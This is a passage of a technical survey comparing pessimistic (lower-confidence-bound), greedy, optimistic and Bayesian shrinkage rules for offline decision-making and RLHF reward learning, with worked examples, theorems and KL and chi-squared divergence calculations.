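Subtracting a width at every state and action can be too cautious, because it assumes the worst everywhere at once. Suppose a policy earns x in half of all situations and y in the other half. The data show that x + y is within 0.1 of 1, but x and y could each be anywhere between 0 and 1. The policy is worth (x + y)/2, which is at least 0.45. Using the separate lower bounds for x and y gives a bound of 0.

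*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) bounds the value of the whole policy instead. The learner starts with a class F of candidate value functions, such as all those a given model can represent. For each policy π, it keeps only the functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. The lower bound for π is the smallest value that any remaining function assigns to it at the starting state, and the learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound.

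To test a function f, the learner computes f's average squared error in predicting the reward plus f's own discounted value at the next state. Even the true value function has a positive error when rewards and next states are random, so the learner subtracts the smallest error that any function in F achieves on the same targets and keeps f if the difference is small.

This test works only if F contains a good approximation to the backup of each of its members, a condition called completeness. Without it, even the function with the smallest error might fit poorly, which would make the subtraction misleading. Making F larger does not always help, since each new function needs its own backup in the class. A second condition, realizability, requires F to contain a good approximation to the true value function of every policy under consideration. Both conditions are common in analyses with uniform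 coverage. Xie and colleagues needed only these two conditions for their guarantee, whereas methods that penalize individual points usually require additional assumptions.

If the true value function of each policy passes the test, each lower bound is valid. Regret relative to any policy is then at most the range of values that the passing functions give that policy at the start. Xie and colleagues divide this range into an on-support error, from states and actions that the data cover, and an off-support error, from the rest. The on-support error shrinks as 1/√n with n observations, except for a component that reflects how far F violates the two conditions and does not shrink with more data. The off-support error depends on how often the policy leaves the covered region and how much the passing functions differ outside it. The division is used only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for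 whichever division makes the total smallest.

In the linear case with few actions, the bound of Xie and colleagues requires about d times less data than the bound of Jin and colleagues. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) show in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* that some of this advantage depends on the exact shape of the set of functions the rule keeps. In a linear contextual bandit, the rule of Xie and colleagues keeps all coefficient vectors in a ball around the regression estimate, after rescaling by the data. The ball needs a radius of order √d to contain the true vector, because it must allow for errors in all d directions together. With that radius, it also contains vectors whose whole error lies in one direction.

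Li and colleagues use a box instead, which limits the error in each direction separately. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their guarantee is never worse than the ball's and can be better by a factor of √d. With 100 features, that could mean needing 100 times less data for the same regret. If every state-action pair has its own feature, bounding whole policies with the box gives the same choice as the ordinary LCB rule, which picks the action with the highest lower bound in each state.

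The original rule is also infeasible on large problems because it has to find the lower bound of every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues give a second, practical version that alternates between evaluating the current policy pessimistically and changing it slightly. Its regret bound shrinks only as n^(−1/5) in general and n^(−1/3) in the linear case, so halving the bound takes 32 and 8 times as much data, respectively, compared with 4 times for the original rule.

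### When the data miss the good policies

All of these bounds are small only if the data cover some good policy. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who always uses one treatment. The doctor's records contain nothing about the other treatments, so even the best learner's regret may never shrink, however many records there are.

Yin and Wang measure this loss with an imaginary environment in which every action missing from the data leads to a dead end with no reward. Their bound on regret is the average number of steps that the optimal policy would lose to the dead end, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the optimal policy has a 30% chance of taking a missing action at step 4. It would then lose steps 4 to 10 with probability 0.3, so the part of the bound that doesn't shrink is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, out of a possible 10.

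Jin and colleagues' bound also holds without any coverage, but it can be far less informative. An untried action has a width of order H, so if there is one at every step, the bound grows to order H², even though no policy can lose more than H. The off-support error in Xie and colleagues' bound can be small even for untried actions if all the surviving functions agree about them. This agreement comes from the choice of F, so it is only as trustworthy as the assumption that F contains the true values.

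However poorly the data cover other policies, they perfectly cover the policy that generated them, with a coefficient of 1. Xie and colleagues show that if this policy is among the candidates and F meets the two conditions, the learned policy is worse than it by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. For the clumsy doctor's records, this guarantees a policy about as good as the doctor's. Even if one of the untried treatments would cure every patient, its lower bound would stay at zero, no matter how many more records came from the same doctor.

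## Whether pessimism is better than its rivals

A guarantee for the LCB rule does not show that other rules do worse. Xiao and colleagues compared the LCB rule with greedy choice and with the optimistic rule, which picks the option with the highest estimate plus width. By one common standard, the optimistic rule is as good as the LCB rule, even though optimism seems reckless with offline data. Optimism is standard for learners who can keep collecting data, because trying a promising but poorly known option soon reveals whether it is good. An offline learner has to choose without that test.

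### The same worst case for every rule

The comparison covers every rule that picks the option with the highest value of

mᵢ + α/√nᵢ

for some fixed number α. Write β for √(2 log(k/δ)). Setting α = −β gives the LCB rule, α = 0 gives greedy choice, and α = β gives the optimistic rule.

A rule's worst case is its largest average regret over all possible true values between 0 and 1, with the numbers of observations held fixed. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a lower worst case. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a suitable δ, every rule with α from −β to β is minimax optimal up to a factor of order √log(kn), where n is the total number of observations.

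This result comes from the option with the fewest observations. Suppose it has n_min observations with a noise standard deviation of 1, and its true value is either 1/√n_min above or 1/√n_min below the known value of another option. Its average then falls on the wrong side of the known value 16% of the time. A rule that favours this option makes fewer mistakes when the option is better but more when it is worse, so every rule errs at least 16% of the time in one of the two cases. The rule's regret in that case is at least 0.16/√n_min, and more data on the other options would not lower this bound.

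In the other direction, suppose every option's average is within its width of the true value. Adding or subtracting up to one width then leaves each option's score within two widths of its true value. The regret is therefore at most four times the largest width, whether α is positive or negative, and the largest width belongs to the option with the fewest observations.

This standard is too coarse to distinguish the rules. In the 21-option example, four times the largest width is 6.95 for both greedy choice and the LCB rule, although their average regrets were 0.48 and 0.0002, respectively.

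Berman and colleagues cite several proofs that greedy choice is also minimax optimal for regret in randomized experiments with large samples. Their own simulations used equally noisy treatments, so the simulations cannot distinguish between the three rules.

### Which data suit which rule

Xiao and colleagues also derive a separate bound for each rule, which depends on the true values. As before, the LCB rule's regret is at most the minimum over i of (gapᵢ + 2bᵢ) when the confidence intervals hold. For the optimistic rule,

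regret ≤ min over i of (gapᵢ + the largest 2bⱼ among options j worse than i).

A worse option j can win only if its upper bound is above i's upper bound, which is at least i's true value. Since j's upper bound is at most 2bⱼ above j's true value, j is worse than i by at most 2bⱼ.

The LCB rule therefore needs plenty of data on one good option, while the optimistic rule needs plenty of data on all the bad ones. Greedy choice needs both, because its bound is the minimum over i of (gapᵢ + bᵢ + the largest bⱼ among options worse than i).

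The 21-option example, in which the optimistic rule almost always picks a worthless option, suits the LCB rule. If the numbers of observations are swapped, so that the worthless options have 400 each and the best one has 4, the optimistic rule finds the best option in all but about one repetition in 25,000. Greedy choice finds it 79% of the time, and the LCB rule 1% of the time.

The same pattern explains the 100-option simulations by Xiao and colleagues. The LCB rule did best when 30% of the data came from one good option and the rest was split evenly among the others. The optimistic rule did best when only the best option, or only the ten best, had very few trials.

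If chance decides which options get the data, the case that favours the optimistic rule is usually the rarer one. Suppose m of the k options have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. The LCB rule's bound is then lower than the optimistic rule's unless the m well-observed options are exactly the m worst. If every set of m options is equally likely to be well observed, the probability of that exception is 1/2 when k = 2 and m = 1, and 1/252 when k = 10 and m = 5.

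Xiao and colleagues checked that actual regret behaves the same way. They generated up to 10,000 problems for each k, with true values spread roughly between 0.25 and 0.75, and gave a random half or quarter of the options 100 observations each. As k grew, the share of problems on which the LCB rule beat both rivals quickly approached 1. In a separate test with two options, the LCB rule and the optimistic rule each did best on half the problems.

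### No rule is best on every problem

A stricter standard would require a rule to do nearly as well on each problem as the best rule for that problem. The rules used for comparison must be restricted, because a rule that always picks option 1 has no regret whenever option 1 is best. Xiao and colleagues compare a rule only with those whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum. They prove that even with this restriction, no rule has regret within a constant factor of the lowest among these rules on every problem.

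Two options with 100 observations each and true values 0.4 apart illustrate the proof. Greedy choice picks the worse option with probability 0.0023. Another rule picks option 1 unless option 2's average is more than 0.2 higher. This rule errs about 200 times less often than greedy choice if option 1 is better, but it errs 8% of the time if option 2 is better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two hypotheses, implies that every rule errs at least as often as greedy choice in one of the two cases. In that case, the rule therefore errs at least 200 times as often as the best available rule. With 400 observations each and a required lead of 0.1, the factor is about 10,000.

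These ratios are large because the regrets are tiny. With 100 observations per option, greedy choice loses less than 0.001 on average, so a better rule could gain little. The swapped 21-option example is a more practical objection to any universal rule, because the wrong rule loses nearly 0.5 there.

### A standard that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues do defend the LCB rule. They measure a problem's difficulty by the error someone would make in estimating the best option's value after being told which option it is. This error is of order 1/√nₐ, where nₐ is the number of observations of the best option. The LCB rule's regret is at most a constant times √log n times this error, if δ shrinks suitably as the data grow.

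Greedy choice and the optimistic rule have no such guarantee. Suppose the best option has a huge number of observations, and the only other option is worse by 0.1 and has one observation. The best option's value is then easy to estimate, but greedy choice still picks the worse option 46% of the time. The optimistic rule picks it more than half the time, and the LCB rule with δ = 0.05 picks it about 0.2% of the time.

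This defence depends on how one measures difficulty. If difficulty were measured by the error in estimating the least-observed inferior option, the optimistic rule would be better by the same reasoning, since its regret is at most twice the largest width among the inferior options. Xiao and colleagues therefore claim only to have identified when pessimism helps, which is when the data are good for predicting the best option's value.

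They present their results as a challenge to the earlier claims by Buckman, Jin and their colleagues that pessimism is optimal. The two sets of results are compatible because they assume adversaries with different powers. When the number of observations of each option is fixed, the adversary can make the least-observed option the best one. A bound on the coverage coefficient C rules this out. If C is at most 2, for instance, the best option must supply at least half of the data on average. The adversary can still give a bad option a single observation, as in the example above, which hurts greedy and optimistic choice much more than the LCB rule.

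Optimality under bounded coverage therefore applies to datasets in which someone has already tried the good options often. The chooser cannot confirm this from the observations alone, because an option with hardly any data could still be the best, and so has to know something about how the data were collected.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend a different remedy for the optimizer's curse. Before looking at the estimates, the chooser states a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values. The chooser then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate into a posterior distribution, and picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

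Suppose the prior for a true value μ is normal with mean p and standard deviation τ, and the estimate m has normal noise with standard error s. The posterior density of μ is then proportional to

exp(−(μ − p)²/(2τ²) − (m − μ)²/(2s²)).

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − p)/τ² = (m − μ)/s², and therefore

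posterior mean = w × m + (1 − w) × p, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The posterior mean shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean, and it shrinks noisier estimates further. If the prior is right, the posterior mean is the average true value across all cases that would produce these data. This holds for the chosen option too, because the data determine which option is chosen, so the chooser is not disappointed on average. A comment below the online summary *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler on this point. The original estimates are unbiased for given true values, but the chooser knows only the estimates. Because the posterior mean is the average true value given the data, no other rule can have a lower average regret under the prior than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean.

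In the 21-option example, the standard errors are 0.05 for the good option and 0.5 for the others, so a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25 gives weights of 0.0625/0.065 ≈ 0.96 and 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2. An average of 0.5 for the good option becomes 0.48, and the highest average among the worthless options, typically 0.93, becomes 0.19. A worthless option wins about once in 7,000 repetitions, compared with once in 2,500 under the LCB rule.

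A prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives weights of 0.998 and 0.8, which makes the choice close to greedy. The table shows the average regret of each rule in the original example and in the swapped version.

| Rule | Best option has 400 observations, the others 4 | Best option has 4 observations, the others 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| LCB rule | 0.0002 | 0.49 |
| Optimistic rule | 0.50 | 0.00002 |
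| Shrinkage, prior standard deviation 0.25 | 0.00007 | 0.23 |
| Shrinkage, prior standard deviation 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

With the narrower prior, shrinkage is about as safe as the LCB rule in the first case and loses less than half as much in the second. It subtracts (1 − w)(m − p), which depends on how far the estimate is above the prior mean, and it raises estimates that are below the prior mean. An untried option keeps the prior mean, so shrinkage will pick it if every other option has turned out worse than expected. The LCB rule never picks an untried option while there is data on another, because the untried option's width is infinite unless the possible values have a known range.

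The LCB rule can also be much too cautious on average. Suppose the true values of all 21 options come from the prior with a standard deviation of 0.25, and only one option has 400 observations. The best option is worth 0.47 on average. Shrinkage picks an option worth 0.24 on average, greedy choice picks one worth 0.21, and the LCB rule picks one worth only 0.05. The LCB rule picks the well-measured option about nine times in ten, and under this prior that option is no better on average than the rest. In the simulations where the LCB rule usually won, a quarter or half of the options had plenty of data, so at least one of them was nearly always good.

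Shrinkage and the LCB rule can also give nearly the same results. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes whose true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half of the programmes and 200 for the other half, which were called "speculative". Greedy choice picked a speculative programme 93% of the time. Shrinkage, with weights of 0.8 for the better-measured programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, picked a better-measured programme 90% of the time and saved the most lives on average. The LCB rule with δ = 0.05 would almost always pick a better-measured programme too, and would save only about 1% fewer lives than shrinkage.

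### What each rule asks of the chooser

Shrinkage needs a prior that the chooser trusts. If one of the twenty rarely tried options were worth 1.0, shrinkage with the narrower prior would find it 0.6% of the time, compared with 2% for the LCB rule and 56% for greedy choice. A value of 1.0 is four standard deviations above that prior's mean, so shrinkage discounts even strong evidence for it as probably luck.

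With many options, the estimates can help to set the prior. If their variance is 12,500 and the errors have a variance of 2,500, the true values have a variance of about 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100. But titotal points out that charity evaluators seldom know the error variance. They also rarely know whether the distributions are normal or how strongly errors are correlated across programmes. GiveWell, one such evaluator, relies partly on judgement instead. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because nearly all the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

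Companies that run thousands of online experiments are better placed because they can compare many estimates of the same kind. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) propose a Bayesian method for such companies that gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. They designed it to be less sensitive to the choice of prior.

The LCB rule scores each option by its worst plausible value. This requires a model of the noise but no prior for the true values. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences lead to this kind of choice. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black. If a fair coin decides which bet they hold, they win with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn. Many people prefer the coin flip to either bet.

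Two of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this preference. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone who is indifferent between two options never ranks a random mixture of them below either one. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option whose result is certain. Classical expected utility theory requires this for any third option, which would rule out preferring the coin toss. The remaining, more familiar axioms require that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that an option at least as good in every state of the world rank at least as high.

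Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets these axioms chooses as if they had a set of probability distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, and a win is worth 1, the lowest expected utility is 0.3 for either bet and 0.5 for the coin toss.

The LCB rule has this form when the set contains every distribution whose true values lie within the confidence intervals, since the lowest value of option i is then mᵢ − bᵢ. Shrinkage also has this form, with the posterior as the only distribution in the set. The axioms allow both and do not determine the size of the set. They can therefore justify taking the lowest value for someone whose preferences satisfy them, but not any particular interval width.

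Minimizing the largest possible regret is also a kind of worst-case thinking, but it can lead to a different choice from the LCB rule. Suppose that option A has an estimate of 0.5 and a width of 0.17, and option B has an estimate of 0.93 and a width of 1.74. The LCB rule picks A, whose lowest plausible value is 0.33, compared with −0.81 for B. But picking A could mean missing out on as much as 2.67 − 0.33 = 2.34, while picking B could mean missing out on at most 0.67 + 0.81 = 1.48, so minimizing the largest regret favors B. With two options, both maximum regrets include the sum of the two widths, so this rule always makes the greedy choice, which is the option with the higher estimate.

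## Pessimistic learning from human comparisons

The rules compared so far start from numerical measurements of each option. RLHF usually starts from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which developers turn into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that each response a to a prompt s has a reward r(s, a), and that labellers prefer a to b with probability

exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + exp(r(s, b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(s, a) − r(s, b)))).

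Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show whether the responses are all good or all bad. This does not affect greedy choice, but it does affect a lower confidence bound, because comparisons alone put no limit on how low a single response's reward might be.

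### Scoring a policy by its worst plausible reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) adapted pessimism to this kind of data in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, the features could be the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. The learner first finds the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

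Let x be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* satisfy

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ f, where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here C is an unspecified constant, λ is a small positive number, B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is longer in directions that labellers have compared less often.

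The learner then scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Let φ̄ be the average of φ(s, a) over prompts when the policy chooses the responses, and let v be a fixed reference vector. The score is

θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − f√((φ̄ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄ − v)).

This closed form follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how far a linear function can fall within an ellipsoid. The first term is the policy's estimated advantage over v, and the second is its width.

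To see why v is needed, suppose one prompt has two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them provides no information about the first weight. Without v, the width of either response grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Subtracting v = (1, 0) from the first response's features leaves (0, 1), and the square root is then at most 1. The comparisons can determine how much better the first response is than the second without determining how good it is on its own.

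The regret bound has the same proof as in the bandit case. If θ* is in the ellipsoid, then

regret ≤ 2f√((φ̄* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄* − v)),

where φ̄* is the average feature vector of the optimal policy. For small λ, four times as many comparisons halve f, and f grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. The other square root measures coverage. It is small if labellers have often compared responses that differ from each other in the way that the optimal policy differs from v. As in offline reinforcement learning, the bound also holds relative to any other policy that the data cover well.

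Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the coverage term is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a regret below order Λ√(d/n). Pessimism achieves this rate, apart from constants such as γ. They extend the guarantee to rankings of several responses, including when each ranking is split into pairs, as OpenAI did for its early model InstructGPT.

### Four actions and one misleading comparison

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and four actions to show that greedy choice can fail on such data. The true weights on two features are −1 and 0.1. A third feature is zero for every action and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. Labellers compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 cases, and a₂ with a₃ once. They never see a₄, the best action.

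The only evidence about the first weight is one comparison of a₂ with a₃. The worse action, a₂, wins it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. When it does, the estimate of the first weight becomes about 1.36, the largest value the limit B = 2 allows. The table shows a typical result when a₂ wins, with n = 10,000, v = 0 and f = 5/√n. This value of f makes the ellipsoid large enough to contain the true weights about 98% of the time.

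| Action | Features | True reward | Estimate | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Greedy choice picks a₁ and loses 1.0, while the pessimistic rule picks a₄. As n grows, the average regret of greedy choice approaches about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 on this average for every n above 1, but their written proof covers only n above 500. The bound also holds for smaller n, because a₂'s win almost always makes the first weight positive, and greedy choice then picks a₁ or a₂.

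The regret bound for pessimism shrinks as 1/√n. With the f used here, the rule usually picks a₃, for a regret of 0.1, until n reaches about 2,500. After that, it picks a₄ increasingly often. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. As n grew, the average regret fell for the pessimistic rule but not for greedy choice.

Greedy choice fails because the number of comparisons between a₂ and a₃ does not grow with n. If they made up 1% of all comparisons, there would be 100 of them at n = 10,000, and the chance of a₂ winning at least half of them would be less than 1 in 100,000. More data would then correct the greedy choice.

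The success of pessimism depends on the choice v = 0, which happens to be the feature vector of a₃. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is a₂'s because a₂ appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, the widths of a₃ and a₄ are both about 5, while the width of a₁ is 0.05. The rule then nearly always picks a₁ and loses 1.0, which is worse than greedy choice. The theorem still holds, because the regret bound relative to a₂ is about 10. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the policy, but this is true only of greedy choice.

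One comparison is not enough to determine whether a₁ and a₂ are better than a₃ and a₄. A rule that penalizes the uncertainty in this comparison stays with the pair that contains the baseline. If the first weight were +1 instead of −1, the rule would choose a₄ with a₃ as the baseline, although a₁ would be better by 1.0. The example therefore shows that greedy choice can fail indefinitely and that pessimism can succeed, but only if the baseline is close to a good policy.

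### Penalizing averages or single responses

The rule penalizes a policy's average features, whereas the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues subtracts a width for each state and action. Penalizing the average is milder because the square root in the width is a norm, a measure of a vector's length, and the triangle inequality implies that the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

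Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the chosen responses have features (1, 1) and (1, −1) relative to v. Let the width be 0.1 for one unit of the first feature and 2 for one unit of the second. Each response then has a width of √(0.1² + 2²), or about 2.0, so penalizing the responses separately subtracts about 2.0 from the policy's average reward. The policy's average features are (1, 0), so penalizing the average subtracts only 0.1. If the second feature were the use of bullet points, the policy would use more of them than the baseline on one prompt and fewer on the other, so an error in their estimated value would cancel out in the policy's average reward.

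Xie and colleagues' method of bounding whole policies exploits the same kind of cancellation.

Penalizing responses separately lets the learner choose the best response to each prompt independently, while a penalty on the average links the choices on all prompts. With separate penalties, the two-width bound also holds for each prompt, whereas a policy with a good average may still do badly on some prompts. But separate penalties require a separate baseline for each prompt, because comparisons within a prompt cannot determine how rewards differ between prompts. With a penalty on the average, v only has to match the average features of a baseline policy.

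*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) also penalizes the policy as a whole. It multiplies each change in a response's probability, relative to a reference policy, by the standard deviation of that response's estimated reward. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squares of these products. The paper proves that the probability of the new policy being worse than the reference policy is at least as low with a limit on this quantity as with a limit that ignores the standard deviations. In an example with three options, this probability fell from 39% to 0.15%.

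This result assumes that the errors in the estimated rewards are independent and normal, so a policy that spreads its changes over 10,000 responses can average away most of the error. Errors in a linear reward are not independent, because a wrong weight on one feature affects every response that has the feature. If the weight on length is too high, spreading the probability over 10,000 long responses does not reduce the error.

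### How far the assumptions hold

Zhu and colleagues treat the features as known and fixed, but note that training the InstructGPT reward model also changed its features. They leave open how to construct a valid confidence bound when the features change slowly during training. They mention several approximations for neural networks, but their guarantee doesn't cover any of them.

The true reward must also be linear in the features. Suppose the only feature is length, and quality rises up to 200 words and falls beyond that. If all the responses in the data are shorter than 200 words, the model learns that longer is better. It then predicts a high reward for a 1,000-word response, and the confidence interval around that prediction shrinks as 1/√n. With enough comparisons, the pessimistic rule makes the same mistake as greedy choice.

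The labellers must also follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, if 73% prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c, then 88% prefer a to c. The model also rules out majorities that prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Differences in taste among labellers can also make the learned rewards wrong. Suppose a's reward is 5 higher than b's for 40% of labellers and 2 lower for the other 60%. On average a's reward is 0.8 higher, but labellers pick a only 47% of the time, so the fitted model gives b a slightly higher reward. Zhu and colleagues leave other models of choice to future work.

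Even when all these assumptions hold, a small γ can make the guarantee very weak, because the number of comparisons needed for a given bound grows as 1/γ². γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible reward differences. If these differences can be as large as D, then γ = 1/(2 + exp(D) + exp(−D)). Zhu and colleagues set D to LB for pairwise comparisons, where L is the largest length of a feature vector, but two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB. They use 2LB in their later theorem on splitting rankings into pairs.

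| Largest reward difference, D | How often labellers prefer the better response | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

The slope matters because near-unanimous choices carry little information about the size of a difference. Labellers prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so distinguishing the two takes many comparisons.

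The theorem's bound is too cautious here because it assumes every comparison is as uninformative as the least informative one. Zhu and colleagues also derive the large-sample errors of θ̂, where each comparison is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), and p is the probability that the first response wins. This weight is the slope at that comparison's own reward difference. The data required therefore grow at most as 1/γ, and more slowly if most comparisons are between similar responses.

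The formula for f would still give very large widths. With D = 5, 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, f is about 15 times the unspecified constant C, while no two rewards differ by more than 5. In practice the developer has to tune f, and the stated probability of 1 − δ then no longer applies.

### General rewards and whole sequences

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a linear reward. Their learner starts from any class of candidate reward functions, such as those that a neural network can represent, and finds the one under which the recorded choices are most probable. It keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the best candidate's. For each policy, it then finds the smallest advantage over a reference distribution of responses under any of the kept candidates, and it picks the policy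 for which this smallest advantage is largest.

If the class contains the true reward, the value of the learned policy falls short of any target policy's value by at most order

Cκ√(log(𝒩/δ)/n).

Here 𝒩 measures the size of the class, κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the preference curve, and C measures how well the comparisons cover the difference between the target policy and the reference distribution. For a linear reward, log 𝒩 is roughly the number of features, and the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The data requirement contains a factor of exp(2r_max) instead of exp(4LB), where r_max is the largest possible reward. If LB is 5 but rewards only range from 0 to 2, this factor falls from about 485 million to about 55.

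C is zero if the target policy is the reference distribution, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each pair as the reference, which guarantees that the learned policy is no worse than those responses. In the four-action example, where nearly all the data come from a₁ and a₂, picking a₁ satisfies this guarantee.

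Zhan and colleagues also analyse sequences of actions that labellers compare only as a whole. Good coverage of each step is then not enough. With ten independent steps and a coverage coefficient of 2 for each, the coefficient for the whole sequence can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024. They prove that for some problems with good coverage of each step, no method can make the average regret shrink to zero, however many comparisons it has. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning avoids this problem because its data include the reward at every step.

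Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on the log-likelihood with a penalty, which makes the method practical.

### Conditions under which greedy choice is enough

More recent theory has identified conditions under which pessimism is unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the common case where the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It proves that using the estimated reward without adjustment brings regret, including the penalty, below ε with on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Earlier pessimistic methods had achieved the same order. The result also holds for preferences that no reward can represent, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a.

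Let η be the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The proof uses the fact that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that could be optimal. In the four-action example, a₄ never appears in the data, so the data do not cover a reference policy that can choose a₄.

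The guarantee depends on a constant that grows exponentially with η. In the Bradley–Terry case, the number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues require is proportional to η exp(2η + 1), which is about 20 for η = 1 and 13 billion for η = 10. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. Their simulations, with six actions and η = 1, tested learners that could keep collecting data. Greedy choice had slightly higher total regret than optimistic rules. They did not compare greedy choice with pessimism on offline data.

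*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers only whether the response with the highest estimated reward is truly the best. If the reference policy generated both responses in every comparison, the average regret of greedy choice falls as exp(−cn) for some positive constant c. This result assumes that the class of candidate rewards contains the true one, and that every candidate scores its best response above all others by some minimum margin.

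This is consistent with the lower bound of order √(d/n) that Zhu and colleagues proved, because their hardest problems have gaps between actions that shrink as n grows, and a fixed minimum margin rules those problems out. The number c can also be extremely small. Kang's guarantee covers every response that the reference policy could produce. If the best one appears once in a billion samples, the data will hardly ever include it, and greedy choice may need an impractical number of comparisons to find it.

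## Staying close to the reference policy as a form of pessimism

Developers rarely compute confidence sets when they train a language model. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, like the one in Wu and colleagues' greedy guarantee. This penalty can serve the same purpose as a confidence width if the reference policy also wrote the responses that labellers compared, because the data then contain few examples of responses that policy rarely writes.

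Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y to a prompt. Among n responses sampled from it, about nπ_ref(y) will be y, so the LCB rule would give y a confidence interval with width proportional to 1/√(nπ_ref(y)). A developer can therefore tell from the reference policy's probabilities which responses have wide intervals.

### KL and chi-squared divergence

The two penalties compared here depend on the ratio z(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which the new policy π multiplies the probability of a response y. The KL divergence is the average of log z over responses drawn from π. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (z − 1)² over responses drawn from π_ref, though many texts leave out the half.

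Suppose training raises one response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, and the others shrink in proportion, from a total of 0.999 to 0.5. Then z is 500 for the first response and 0.5005 for the rest, so

KL = 0.5 × log 500 + 0.5 × log 0.5005 = 2.76,

chi-squared = ½ × (0.001 × 499² + 0.999 × 0.4995²) = 124.6.

If the response had started with a probability of one in a million, KL would be 6.2 and chi-squared about 125,000. Making the response a thousand times rarer multiplies chi-squared by a thousand, but KL by only 2.25.

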